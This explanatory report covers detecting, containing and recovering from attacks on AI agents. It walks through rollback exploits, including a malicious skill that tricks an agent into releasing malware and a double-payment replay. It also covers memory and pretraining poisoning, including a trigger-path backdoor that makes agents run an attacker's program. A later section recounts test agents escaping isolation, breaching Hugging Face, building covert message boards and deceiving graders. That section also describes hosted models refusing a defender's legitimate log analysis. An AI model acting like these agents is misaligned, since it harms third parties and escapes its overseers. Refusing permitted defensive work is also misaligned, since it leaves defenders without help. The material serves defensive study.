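| Step | Extra cost per hour | Extra loss prevented per hour of attack | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use to no payments | $50 | $2,000 | 2.5% |
| No payments to read only | $300 | $3,000 | 10% |
| Read only to stopped | $400 | $500 | 80% |

After an alarm about one malicious email, there is about a 1% chance that the email fooled the model, so the company should keep making payments. An attempt to pay an unlisted account is much stronger evidence that the model was fooled, and probably justifies read-only operation. If an hour's leak of customer files could cost $300,000, the threshold for read-only operation falls to a 0.1% chance that the model was fooled.

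These thresholds work less well against attackers who know them, because a careful attacker will stay just below them. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) therefore weighs false alarms against the most damage an attacker could do without crossing the threshold. For the assistant, the payment limits cap that damage.

### When to stop completely

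A full stop is safer when staff can't rely on the reduced level. If an intruder has administrator rights over the software that enforces permissions, a system set to "read only" may still be able to make changes. Stopping is also better when reading alone does harm, such as when somebody uses the assistant to search confidential personnel files, or when nobody can say what the attacker controls. Ma and colleagues add that when a task can't be finished safely, stopping is the correct result and shouldn't count as a failure.

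*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers shutting down tests of agents, points out that programs an agent launched may keep running after the agent is stopped, and that a program may even be set to start a task when the agent's regular signal disappears. Staff have to disable that task before stopping the agent. If records of what the agent started are incomplete, they may also have to interrupt unrelated work. For the office assistant, staff should revoke its keys, cancel its scheduled payments and then end the program, keeping logging on throughout.

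The harm from stopping a system depends on who relies on it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, with a caveat about critical infrastructure. Most offices can manage for an afternoon without an assistant, but clinicians like those who used Sentinel can't. A hospital should therefore prefer a read-only level, provided that staff can check the plans against a protected copy.

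## Restoring agents, data and models after an attack

Staff who stop the office assistant, or cut it back to reading, limit the losses but still have to decide when to trust it again. Suppose they discover on a Monday that it has paid $180 to a false account. Three weeks earlier, someone put a file with false bank details for Harlow Paper in the shared folder. The assistant copied the details into its memory, and a clerk who asked it for Harlow's account number copied them into the supplier list. Staff have already suspended payments. They now need to do the following, in this order:

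1. *Preserve evidence.* Staff copy the logs, the assistant's memory, the shared folder and all saved states to storage that the assistant can't write to.
2. *Remove the attacker's access.* They replace keys and passwords and find out how the file got into the folder.
3. *Choose a trusted state.* They use the evidence to work out when the attack began, then look for a saved state from before that date.
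4. *Restore.* They load that state and add back later work that they have checked.
5. *Verify.* They rerun the tests, compare the model's weights with a signed record, and ask the assistant for Harlow's bank details.
6. *Resume.* They return permissions in steps, with payments last.
7. *Watch for the attack's return.* They set alarms for the false account number and for the attacker's known methods.

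If staff restored the assistant first, they would overwrite the memory that shows when the false details arrived. Restoring it before removing the attacker's access would also let the attacker plant the file again. The main exception is when the attacker is still taking money or files. Staff should then cut off access at once, even if they lose some evidence.

They also have to keep monitoring until the affected task has run again. If the company pays Harlow once a month, a week without problems after recovery is very little evidence that the false details are gone.

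### How far back to go

The latest backup is often too recent to restore safely, because the damage may have begun before it was made. In the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before a visible symptom was another 67% of the run. Those errors were ordinary mistakes, and an attacker who plants something and waits can make the gap much longer.

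Going further back is safer but loses more legitimate work. Let $\tau$ be the age of the restored state in days, $c$ the value of one day's legitimate changes, and $h$ the cost of restoring a state that already contains the attack. If $S(\tau)$ is the probability that the attack began more than $\tau$ days ago, the expected cost is

$$K(\tau) = c\tau + hS(\tau)$$

As an invented example, suppose $c$ is $100, $h$ is $5,000, and staff know only that such attacks go unnoticed for 10 days on average, so $S(\tau) = e^{-\tau/10}$. The cost is lowest when $100 = 500e^{-\tau/10}$, at about 16 days. Restoring the backup from 16 days ago costs about $2,600 on average, compared with $4,600 for yesterday's.

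A restore point from 16 days ago would be too recent here, since the file arrived 21 days ago. Staff don't have to guess the arrival date if the logs show it. If the logs also show everything that came from the file, staff may be able to remove only those items and keep the last three weeks of work.

### What a checkpoint saves

A checkpoint is a saved state, and a rollback returns the system to it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 checkpoint systems for agents and sorted them by what they restore:

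- *Framework checkpoints* save the conversation, the agent's progress and its intermediate results, but not its files or running programs. LangGraph makes one after each step of a workflow, and CrewAI after each completed task.
- *Workspace checkpoints* save project files. Hermes makes one just before the agent edits a file, and Cline just after. Neither saves running programs.
- *Whole-machine checkpoints* save all the files and memory in an isolated environment, including running programs. E2B makes one whenever the developer's software asks for it.

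No checkpoint of any kind restores the bank, the mail server or anything else outside the system.

Old checkpoints may also be gone by the time staff need them, because Hermes keeps at most 20 per project by default. An attacker who gets the agent to edit files over enough turns could presumably push out the last clean one, so the company should keep some copies where nothing the agent does can delete them.

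### Why a faithful rollback can be unsafe

Even if a rollback restores every saved item exactly, the result may be a combination of states that never existed together. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with an attack on the agent Hermes. They gave it a malicious *skill*, a file of instructions for a type of task, here preparing a software release. The agent removed malicious code from a project, and a trusted check passed the cleaned version. The skill then directed the agent to look for a file that didn't exist, which interrupted the release, and advised the user to roll back to the checkpoint from before the clean-up. The rollback brought back the malicious code but left the passing result in the agent's conversation. The agent therefore released the malicious version as verified, although the attacker hadn't tampered with the checkpoint or the check.

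A rollback can go wrong like this in five ways. The examples below use the office assistant, and the percentages come from an experiment by Wu and colleagues.

| Failure | In the office assistant | Share of executions |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state | The checkpoint includes the result of an invoice's malware scan but not the scanned file, which someone has since replaced | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | The restored conversation dates from after a correction to the supplier list, and the restored list from before it | 28.2% |
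| Mismatch with the outside world | The restored mailing list includes someone who has since left the company | 11.4% |
| Divergent replay | The assistant rereads an approved invoice and extracts a different amount | 67.7% |
| Unrecorded external effect | The restored record shows an invoice as unpaid although the bank has paid it | 2.3% |

In the experiment, agents worked on 347 tasks in each of five frameworks, for 1,735 executions. After each execution, the researchers' software rolled the agent back to a randomly chosen checkpoint and looked for the five failures. Language models did most of the analysis, but the researchers checked every case by hand and found that 98.7% of the reported failures were real.

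| Framework | Incomplete state | Inconsistent checkpoint | Outside mismatch | Divergent replay | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |

Whole-machine checkpoints eliminated the first two failures, but half of the E2B executions still took a different path when repeated. The frameworks save checkpoints at different moments, so these figures can't be used to rank their security. For example, CrewAI had no outside mismatches because it saved its checkpoints at the start of the task, before the agent had relied on anything outside.

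The overall percentages don't measure how often an attacker could do harm. Wu and colleagues counted a difference as relevant to security if it could make the task fail or change its outcome, which includes many harmless accidents. But they also built attacks on 30 of the confirmed failures, each using a malicious skill, and all 30 worked. The 2.3% for unrecorded effects is probably too low for an office assistant that sends mail and money every day, because few of the test tasks acted on outside services.

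### One approval, two payments

The attack on LangGraph gets an invoice paid twice by exploiting a payment that no checkpoint has recorded. The attacker controls the server from which the agent fetches the receipt, but not the payment service. The agent pays and checks the receipt in a single workflow step, and LangGraph saves a checkpoint only when the whole step is complete.

| Event | Latest checkpoint | Agent's working state | Bank |
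|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves the invoice | Approved, unpaid | Approved, unpaid | No payment |
| The agent submits the payment | Approved, unpaid | Waiting for the receipt | Payment 1 |
| The attacker's server returns an error | Approved, unpaid | Step failed | Payment 1 |
| The framework restores the checkpoint | Approved, unpaid | Approved, unpaid | Payment 1 |
| The agent repeats the step | Approved, unpaid | Waiting for the receipt | Payments 1 and 2 |

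Let $s_0$ and $s_1$ be the agent's states before and after a payment, and let $W_0$ and $W_1$ be the bank's records at those times. An uninterrupted run goes from $(s_0, W_0)$ to $(s_1, W_1)$. Rolling back only the agent produces $(s_0, W_1)$, in which the bank has paid but the agent's next step is still to pay.

Most of the office assistant's checks wouldn't stop the second payment, because it goes to a real supplier, stays under the $200 cap and has a genuine approval. A dishonest supplier that also runs the receipt page could repeat the trick until the payments reached the $2,000 limit.

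### Recording before or after acting

Changing when the agent saves its record does not prevent payment errors after a crash. If the agent pays and crashes before recording the payment, it will pay again. If it records the payment and crashes before paying, the supplier never gets paid.

Wu and colleagues tested recording before acting and recording afterwards on 96 external actions (30 payments, 31 messages and 35 resource changes). The first order failed in 93 cases and the second in 90. The rates are high because the researchers caused a failure between the two operations every time. An accidental crash would rarely fall in that gap, but an attacker who controls the receipt server can cause an error there.

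If the company has to choose whether the software records an action before or after taking it, it should choose the order whose mistakes are easier to fix. It is safer to record a payment before sending it, because a supplier will complain if the payment is missing. The software should revoke a stolen key before recording the revocation, because revoking a key twice does no harm and failing to revoke it could be serious.

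Other remedies are better than choosing an order, and they work best together. One is a *unique transaction identifier*, which the payment software creates when a person approves the invoice, saves with the approval and sends with every attempt to pay. The bank then carries out only one payment for each identifier. The identifier shouldn't depend on the wording of the request because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a model writes the request from scratch each time. If the first attempt names "Harlow Paper" and the second "Harlow Paper Ltd", identifiers computed from those texts would differ and the bank would pay twice.

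Software should also keep a *durable record* outside the checkpoint. Before each payment, it records the identifier and the intended payment, and afterwards it adds the result. When the assistant restarts, the software finds any payments with no recorded result and checks with the bank whether each one went through. If the bank can't look up payments by identifier, someone has to check the account statement.

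The last remedy is a *compensating action*, the kind of reversal Tallam requires for outside effects. If the company asks the supplier to refund the second payment, the request needs its own identifier. Otherwise, a crash during the refund could cause a second refund.

These remedies deal with duplicate and missing actions but not with divergent replay. Wu and colleagues suggest reducing that by saving the required procedure and the conditions for success, so that a restarted agent has fewer choices to make. They also recommend storing fixed values in checkpoints. In saved states, they found 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on outside conditions, including 222 uses of "now". An instruction to "pay what is due now" can cover different invoices after a rollback, unlike one that gives a date. They didn't test these measures.

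### Poisoned memories and documents

Rolling back the assistant's whole memory would discard three weeks of legitimate notes. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could remove only the bad ones. In one example, which closely resembles the Harlow case, a document for a new supplier gives temporary payment details valid until 30 June. The agent saves the details but drops the date, and in July it pays an invoice to the wrong account.

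The researchers tested 310 memory-poisoning cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. The malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases. The researchers then asked each poisoned agent to clean up its memory, without saying which entry was bad. The agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of cases but kept all the memories they were supposed to keep in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%.

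The results varied greatly between combinations of memory system, model and agent program. With the same memory system (A-MEM) and the same model (DeepSeek-V4-Pro), the clean-up succeeded in 87.6% of cases in one agent program and 21.2% in another. Chen and colleagues ran each case once and had the results judged by a language model that agreed with human graders about 91% of the time, so small differences mean little, but this gap is too large to dismiss. A company therefore can't rely on the memory system's reputation alone to judge how well its assistant will recover.

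*memorywire* (2026) proposes a score that takes both kinds of mistake into account. If $E$ is the share of poison removed, $U$ the share of useful memory kept, and $R$ the resistance to the poison's return, the score is

$$C = \frac{2EU}{E+U}\,R$$

Doing nothing gives $E = 0$ and wiping the memory gives $U = 0$, so both score zero. In a test with 30 poisoned entries, rollback and *provenance*, a record of where each entry came from, helped recovery most. Software that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because it searched for signs of injection and leaked secrets, and a false account number looks like a real one. The test was small, and provenance is a feature of the paper's own memory format, but the result makes sense because only their source makes the false details for Harlow suspicious.

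When an entry from a trusted source mixed legitimate information with poison, no automatic method removed the poison without destroying the whole entry. For example, an employee who believed a false file might write "Harlow delivers on Tuesdays and its new account number is…". memorywire's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review.

Without provenance records, staff can work backwards from the harm. *MemAudit* (2026) ranks stored memories by how much the harmful behaviour depends on them and by how oddly they fit with the other memories. Removing the top-ranked memories substantially reduced attack success in a question-answering agent and in one that carries out long tasks. This approach works only after someone has noticed harm, so it may miss a second planted memory that hasn't taken effect yet.

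After deleting a poisoned document from the shared folder, staff also have to rebuild the assistant's search index, because an index often keeps its own copies of the text.

### How few training documents an attacker needs

Poisoned training data is much harder to remove, because a model doesn't store what it learned from each document separately. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that large training sets didn't dilute the poison, though developers once had some reason to hope they would. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

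The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Spot checks are very unlikely to find so few documents. If the clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set contains about 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

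However, an imperfect filter can still prevent a backdoor. If 100 poisoned documents are too few to create one, removing 60% of 250 is enough. If the attacker planted 2,500, the filter would have to remove 96%. These percentages depend on the threshold for one simple behaviour, and more complex behaviours may need more poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive *post-training*, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes earlier research in which poison made up 0.1% of the training data. Three of the four malicious behaviours survived post-training, but the fourth, answering harmful requests, did not persist as strongly.

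In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since tested a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens with documents such as change logs and forum answers. These described the normal response to file paths containing the word "anthropic" as a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. They then turned the models into agents using only clean data. On 92.7% of prompts with such a path, the largest agent (4 billion weights) wrote the command at least once in 32 tries, which implies an average of at least 8% per try. The rate was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, so the later stages did not reduce it.

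Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on normal tasks, and without the trigger they wrote the command in at most 0.06% of tries. The experiment used around 100 million poisoned tokens, far more than the 420,000 in the study by Souly and colleagues, but the attack still sometimes worked at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. Larger models were more vulnerable, although all the models tested were small by current standards.

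### Clean copies, retraining and unlearning

If an intruder has altered the weights on the company's server, recovery is simple. Staff compare the file with the developer's signed record and reload the original. If the backdoor came from the company's fine-tuning, they can return to the model they started from. Restoring a clean version is the best option whenever one exists, because nobody has to find the backdoor's trigger. Restoring removes any later improvements, and it doesn't help if the original training data was poisoned, since every version of the model may contain the backdoor.

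The developer can also retrain the model from scratch on filtered data. This takes about as much compute as the original training, and the backdoor will return if the filter misses too many poisoned documents. Training the existing model further on clean data takes less compute but is unreliable. Souly and colleagues found that this further training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, but the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents survived post-training.

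*Machine unlearning* is an attempt to remove a particular behaviour from an existing model. A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can train the model to respond normally to it, but developers usually don't know the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies a method in which the developer installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

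In 115 experiments on one model with 8 billion weights, installing a second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The survivors listed in the paper total 44, which would put the share nearer 62%. In some of the other cases, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. Unlearning the second backdoor then removed most of the original backdoors that remained. The original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 such runs.

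This is encouraging, but *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports the opposite result for a retriever, the component that finds documents for an agent. The researchers installed a second backdoor that worked 100% of the time, then removed it completely through unlearning, but the original backdoor remained. The two results don't contradict each other, because the systems and backdoors differ. Still, removing the known backdoor is not evidence that the unknown one is gone.

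A low attack success rate can be misleading too. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tests a defence that removes a backdoor from an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to a model. After the repair, the attack never succeeded, but a single training pass over five poisoned examples raised its success rate to 100%. The same training left clean models at 0%, so the repair had apparently suppressed the backdoor without removing what the model had learned. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that, in models that handle images and text, backdoors returned after as few as 50 poisoned samples when the defence worked by cutting out weights. The paper's own method resisted retraining for longer.

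The best available test of whether a backdoor is gone is probably to compare how quickly the repaired model and a clean one relearn the attack. This requires poisoned examples, and therefore the trigger, so a developer who knows only that some training data was bad can't run it. Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in a repaired model's middle layers, even though the model behaved normally.

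A company that uses a repaired model should therefore assume that a backdoor may remain. For the office assistant, a clean older version is better than a newer one that has gone through unlearning, even if the older version drafts worse letters. If there is no clean version, the company has to rely on limits outside the model, such as the payment cap and the supplier list.

### Tracing what inherited the bad state

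By the time staff find the false file, the bank details may be in many other places. Let $D_0$ contain only the file. Staff then repeatedly add whatever someone or something wrote after reading an item already in the set:

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\,y : \text{the writer of } y \text{ had read an item in } D_k\,\}$$

They stop when a round adds nothing new. In the Harlow case, the first round adds the assistant's memory note. The second adds the clerk's entry in the supplier list, and perhaps a weekly summary the assistant sent to the sales department. The third adds a note in the sales department's own assistant, which never had access to the accounts folder. If the company also fine-tunes models on records of past work, later rounds add the training set and then the model trained on it.

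The final set includes harmless items, because many sessions read the file without using the bank details. Staff can check notes and list entries one by one and keep the harmless ones. They can't check a model this way, so they should restore a version from before it was trained on the bad data. Models can also inherit behaviour from other models. Huang and colleagues cite research in which an attacker poisoned what one model observed, and a second model, trained on the first model's records, learned to leak data.

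Staff can trace what the attack affected only if the logs record what each session read and wrote. Without those records, they have to discard or recheck everything written since the attack began, in every system that exchanged information with the assistant. A company that rents its model can't trace which earlier models and data the model was built from, so it depends on the supplier to report a poisoned version.

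There is little evidence on how well such repairs work. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers related to agents that keep updating their own memory, tools or weights. They found much more research on blocking and containing bad information than on repairing what later developed from it or checking whether the problem returned when the agent resumed learning. They also point out that showing recovery takes more proof than showing an attack, because a defender has to consider every place where the bad information could take effect again, while an attacker needs only one path that works.

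### What cannot be restored

Staff can make a leaked password useless by replacing it, but they can't replace a customer's medical history or the terms of a confidential offer. If the assistant has emailed such a file to a stranger, restoring the assistant doesn't delete the stranger's copy. The company can tell the people affected, ask the recipient to delete the file and watch for misuse, but it can't confirm that no copies remain.

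The theft of model weights can't be undone, because the thief keeps a copy even if the developer withdraws the model and releases a new one. The thief can use that copy to prepare attacks on the developer's live service. If the service still uses the stolen model, the developer should assume that attackers know its internals, and retest any probe or classifier that relied on those internals being secret.

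A bank may be able to recover stolen money if it acts before the attacker empties the account. Decisions are harder to reverse. If a manager dropped a supplier because of a false summary, correcting the summary won't restore the contract. The people who relied on false information also need to know it was false, and a list of the assistant's descendants won't include them unless the logs show who read what.

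## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, from detection to recovery

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Hugging Face hosts models, datasets and software that many other AI systems download, so an intruder who altered a popular file there could affect every system that downloaded it. Two companies had to detect, contain and recover from the attack, and both published accounts.

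The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, and relied on isolation to keep them off the internet, but the isolation failed. The agents guessed that Hugging Face held answers to the test and attacked it to get them. Hugging Face therefore did not know who was attacking it, and OpenAI had to discover that its own agents were responsible.

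### The dates

This timeline combines Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's August technical report, and *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT services company noze of Hugging Face's later timeline.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Staff investigate an alert about the agents and let the test continue |
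| 5–6 July | | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, and rebuild it |
| 7 July | | Cyber tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break in, and staff cut their network access on the 13th | |
| 16 July | Discloses the attack, without knowing whose agents they were | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | | Staff act on a new alert and start stopping the test |
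| 20 July | Tells OpenAI it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | | Discloses its part in the attack |
| 23–29 July | Publishes its technical timeline on the 27th | Shuts down the research model and stops training it |
| 26 August | | Publishes its technical report |

### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The server they took over supplied software packages to agents under test, and from May they also used it as a message board. In late May an internal team saw an agent posting there and agents reaching the internet without permission.

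On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. The responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The monitoring chain failed only at its last step, when the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later the agents' activity overloaded the server and it failed. On 5 July responders found that agents had held administrator control for almost nine days. Staff took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and brought a rebuilt server into service early on 6 July. This is close to the order of recovery recommended for the office assistant. But cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again through a different weakness.

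One likely reason is that OpenAI had cleaned the server but kept the model. An experimental research model, never meant for release, drove most of the attack. This model had been in training while the first message board existed, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of a new message board more obvious to the agents. OpenAI's incident response leaders didn't yet understand the message board's significance, so they had little reason to ask what the model had learned from it.

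Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the missed signals, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats them as a failure of response. That description is fair for June, but in July the staff responded quickly and then repaired too little before resuming.

### How Hugging Face found the intruder and recovered

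Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security alerts, and said in its first disclosure that connecting several of these alerts exposed the attack. But according to noze's summary of the later timeline, several security tools produced signals while the attack was running, their priority stayed too low, and nobody connected them in time. The two accounts can both be true if the alerts were eventually connected, but too late.

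The timing probably didn't help, as the agents got in on a Saturday and staff cut their access on Monday. The agents carried out 44% of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators later recovered on that Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". The change suggests a problem like company A's unread mailbox, though Hugging Face doesn't say that its weekend cover was weak.

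To recover, Hugging Face fixed the two weaknesses that had let the agents in, removed their footholds and rebuilt the compromised machines. It also tightened the rules on what may run on its clusters. It replaced the credentials it knew were affected, began replacing others as a precaution, and advised users to replace their access tokens.

The agents had disguised the data they sent out, which made it hard to work out which credentials they had taken. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after they worked out how to decode the traffic. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials found by the simple search, the other three-quarters of the stolen secrets could have remained usable.

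The agents had obtained permission to change source code, so Hugging Face then had to decide whether customers could still trust what they downloaded. Staff reviewed the code for unauthorised changes and found none. They also compared published software with its expected *digests*, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, and everything matched. This check works only if the intruder couldn't change the expected digests too. Staff found signs that an internal database had been read but none that it had been written to, and network records ruled out bulk copying from it.

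Rebuilding systems cannot undo the exposure of the data the agents took. They read five datasets containing test answers. These datasets belonged to customers, according to the Hugging Face summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI reports that the agents also downloaded four private code repositories and put some of the private data they took in public repositories.

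### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face's own account supports the report that commercial models refused to help with the investigation. The company first sent more than 17,000 recorded events to leading models run by other companies, but the providers' safeguards blocked the material, which included real attack commands. The first disclosure doesn't name the models, but noze, drawing on the later timeline, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

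Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. They ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, so the analysis didn't send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. Hugging Face says its analysis agents did in hours what would usually take days.

These were false refusals, and they came when the defender most needed help. Verifying security staff in advance can reduce such refusals, but OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users only after the attack (OpenAI, 2026).

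Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, and says this advice is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The advice seems sound, and a company could easily add the test to its drills. But Hugging Face doesn't report how much time it lost to the refusals or how many mistakes GLM-5.2 made, so the case doesn't show that a local model analyses an attack as well as the hosted models would have if they hadn't refused.

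### How OpenAI contained its own agents

The alert that finally led OpenAI to act came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity involving the package server's access rights. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, over five and a half hours later. Before then, agents read 956 stored secrets and created another administrator account. They also solved one of the test problems in the intended way, three minutes before the shutdown began.

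These agents ran on a different model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. Six days after an undetected compromise on 13 July, they regained control of the server with key material that earlier agents had left there.

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Among files saved from an outside account, staff found credentials for Hugging Face and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August, reports that this reply was how OpenAI realised its agents were responsible. OpenAI's first public statement said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity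 internally". That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's reply to connect it to the attack.

OpenAI then went much further than it had two weeks earlier:

- It blocked ExploitGym from running at all.
- It initially denied all outgoing network access to programs in the affected research environment, and later removed the package server from it.
- It started a full rebuild of the compromised machines, database and storage.
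- On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model, and of models derived from it.

The last step addresses the mistake of early July, because a derived model may have inherited the same behaviour. It was hard to complete. On 23 July staff reported that everything running on the model's family had been shut down, but they then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

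OpenAI is resuming work one type at a time, with monitoring, review, and restrictions on the environment, network access and instructions. When OpenAI reported in August, ExploitGym was still off and lower-risk cyber tests needed separate clearance. OpenAI also used its own models to search the research environment for weaknesses, but it published no results that would let outsiders judge whether the rebuilt environment was ready.

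OpenAI's most relevant change for the future is a new rule that teams should pause work if they can't establish, within 30 minutes of receiving a serious alarm, that it is false. The staff on call on 27 June knew the alarm was real, so under this rule they should have paused the test. OpenAI is also extending the software that monitors its models' tool use and *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, with the aim of notifying staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity.

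The rule will also cause some unnecessary pauses. Their number depends on the false-alarm rate, which OpenAI doesn't give. Several other measures were unfinished in August, including software that stops a test if nobody answers an alarm and a protocol for who may order a shutdown and who may approve a restart.

### Detection times, and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents also got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agents gained access on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), and that OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

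| Incident | Began | Who discovered it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over OpenAI's package server | 26 June | OpenAI, 5 July | 9 days |
| Agents take over the rebuilt server | 13 July | OpenAI, 19 July | 6 days |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | At most 2.4 days |
| The same break-in | 11 July | OpenAI, 20 July | 9 days |
| Agents enter the Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
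| The same access | 19 June | Services Australia, from OpenAI's email of 10 September | 83 days |

(The often-quoted figure of 84 days counts from the US date. The agency noticed the email on 11 September, which also makes 84.)

Hugging Face was by far the quickest to detect its breach, even though it took a weekend to connect its alerts. Services Australia apparently never detected the access itself. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

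For at least 29 of the 83 days, OpenAI knew of the access and Services Australia did not. Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to warn people even with partial information. It had done so in July, when it told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. An organisation that can't detect an attack itself depends on such a warning, so OpenAI's delay lengthened the agency's detection time by more than half. Australia's government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

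The two cases are only roughly comparable. An intruder that takes 17,600 actions in a few days gives defenders a lot to notice, whereas Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated".

OpenAI is still searching its old records for other cases. It says it spends more than $500,000 a day on about 7,000 dedicated GPUs to search roughly 50 petabytes of data, and it has notified over 100 organisations. This search is expensive, and it detects attacks only after the damage has been done.

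### What the evidence supports

The basic facts of the Hugging Face attack are well supported. The two companies, investigating separately, found the same credentials and the same outside account in their records. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation, and JFrog, which makes the package server's software, published a disclosure. breached.company, a security news site, compared all four accounts and found they agree on the forensics. It also reports that METR and Redwood worked on site and took no payment.

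However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. This leaves out the ignored alarm in June, the first rebuild, and all containment after 19 July. These parts matter most for judging OpenAI's resilience, but outsiders must rely mostly on the company's own account of them. The security firm CrowdStrike did check key findings, but OpenAI had hired it as an adviser. Similarly, the finding that nobody tampered with Hugging Face's software comes from Hugging Face, and noze notes that it still lacks independent forensic confirmation.

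OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It adds that in preliminary tests, the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this attack, so judging the first claim by this attack is a little like testing a guard classifier on examples its developers have already seen. OpenAI also received an alarm in June, two weeks before the break-in, and let the test continue.

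Stopping the test on 27 June might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but a later test of the same model might have ended the same way. OpenAI did block the agents' access on 5 July, but the agents found another way to the internet soon after the tests resumed. OpenAI has since changed its isolation, monitoring, training and response all at once, so even a year without incidents wouldn't show which change mattered. To find out, someone would have to run the agents many times in a sealed copy of the environment and change one defence at a time.

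These agents were also unusual attackers. They were trying to get the answers to a test. Some tried to deceive the automated graders, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to hide from people. A criminal group with the same abilities would have worked much harder to stay hidden, and Hugging Face might have needed far longer than a weekend to detect the attack.
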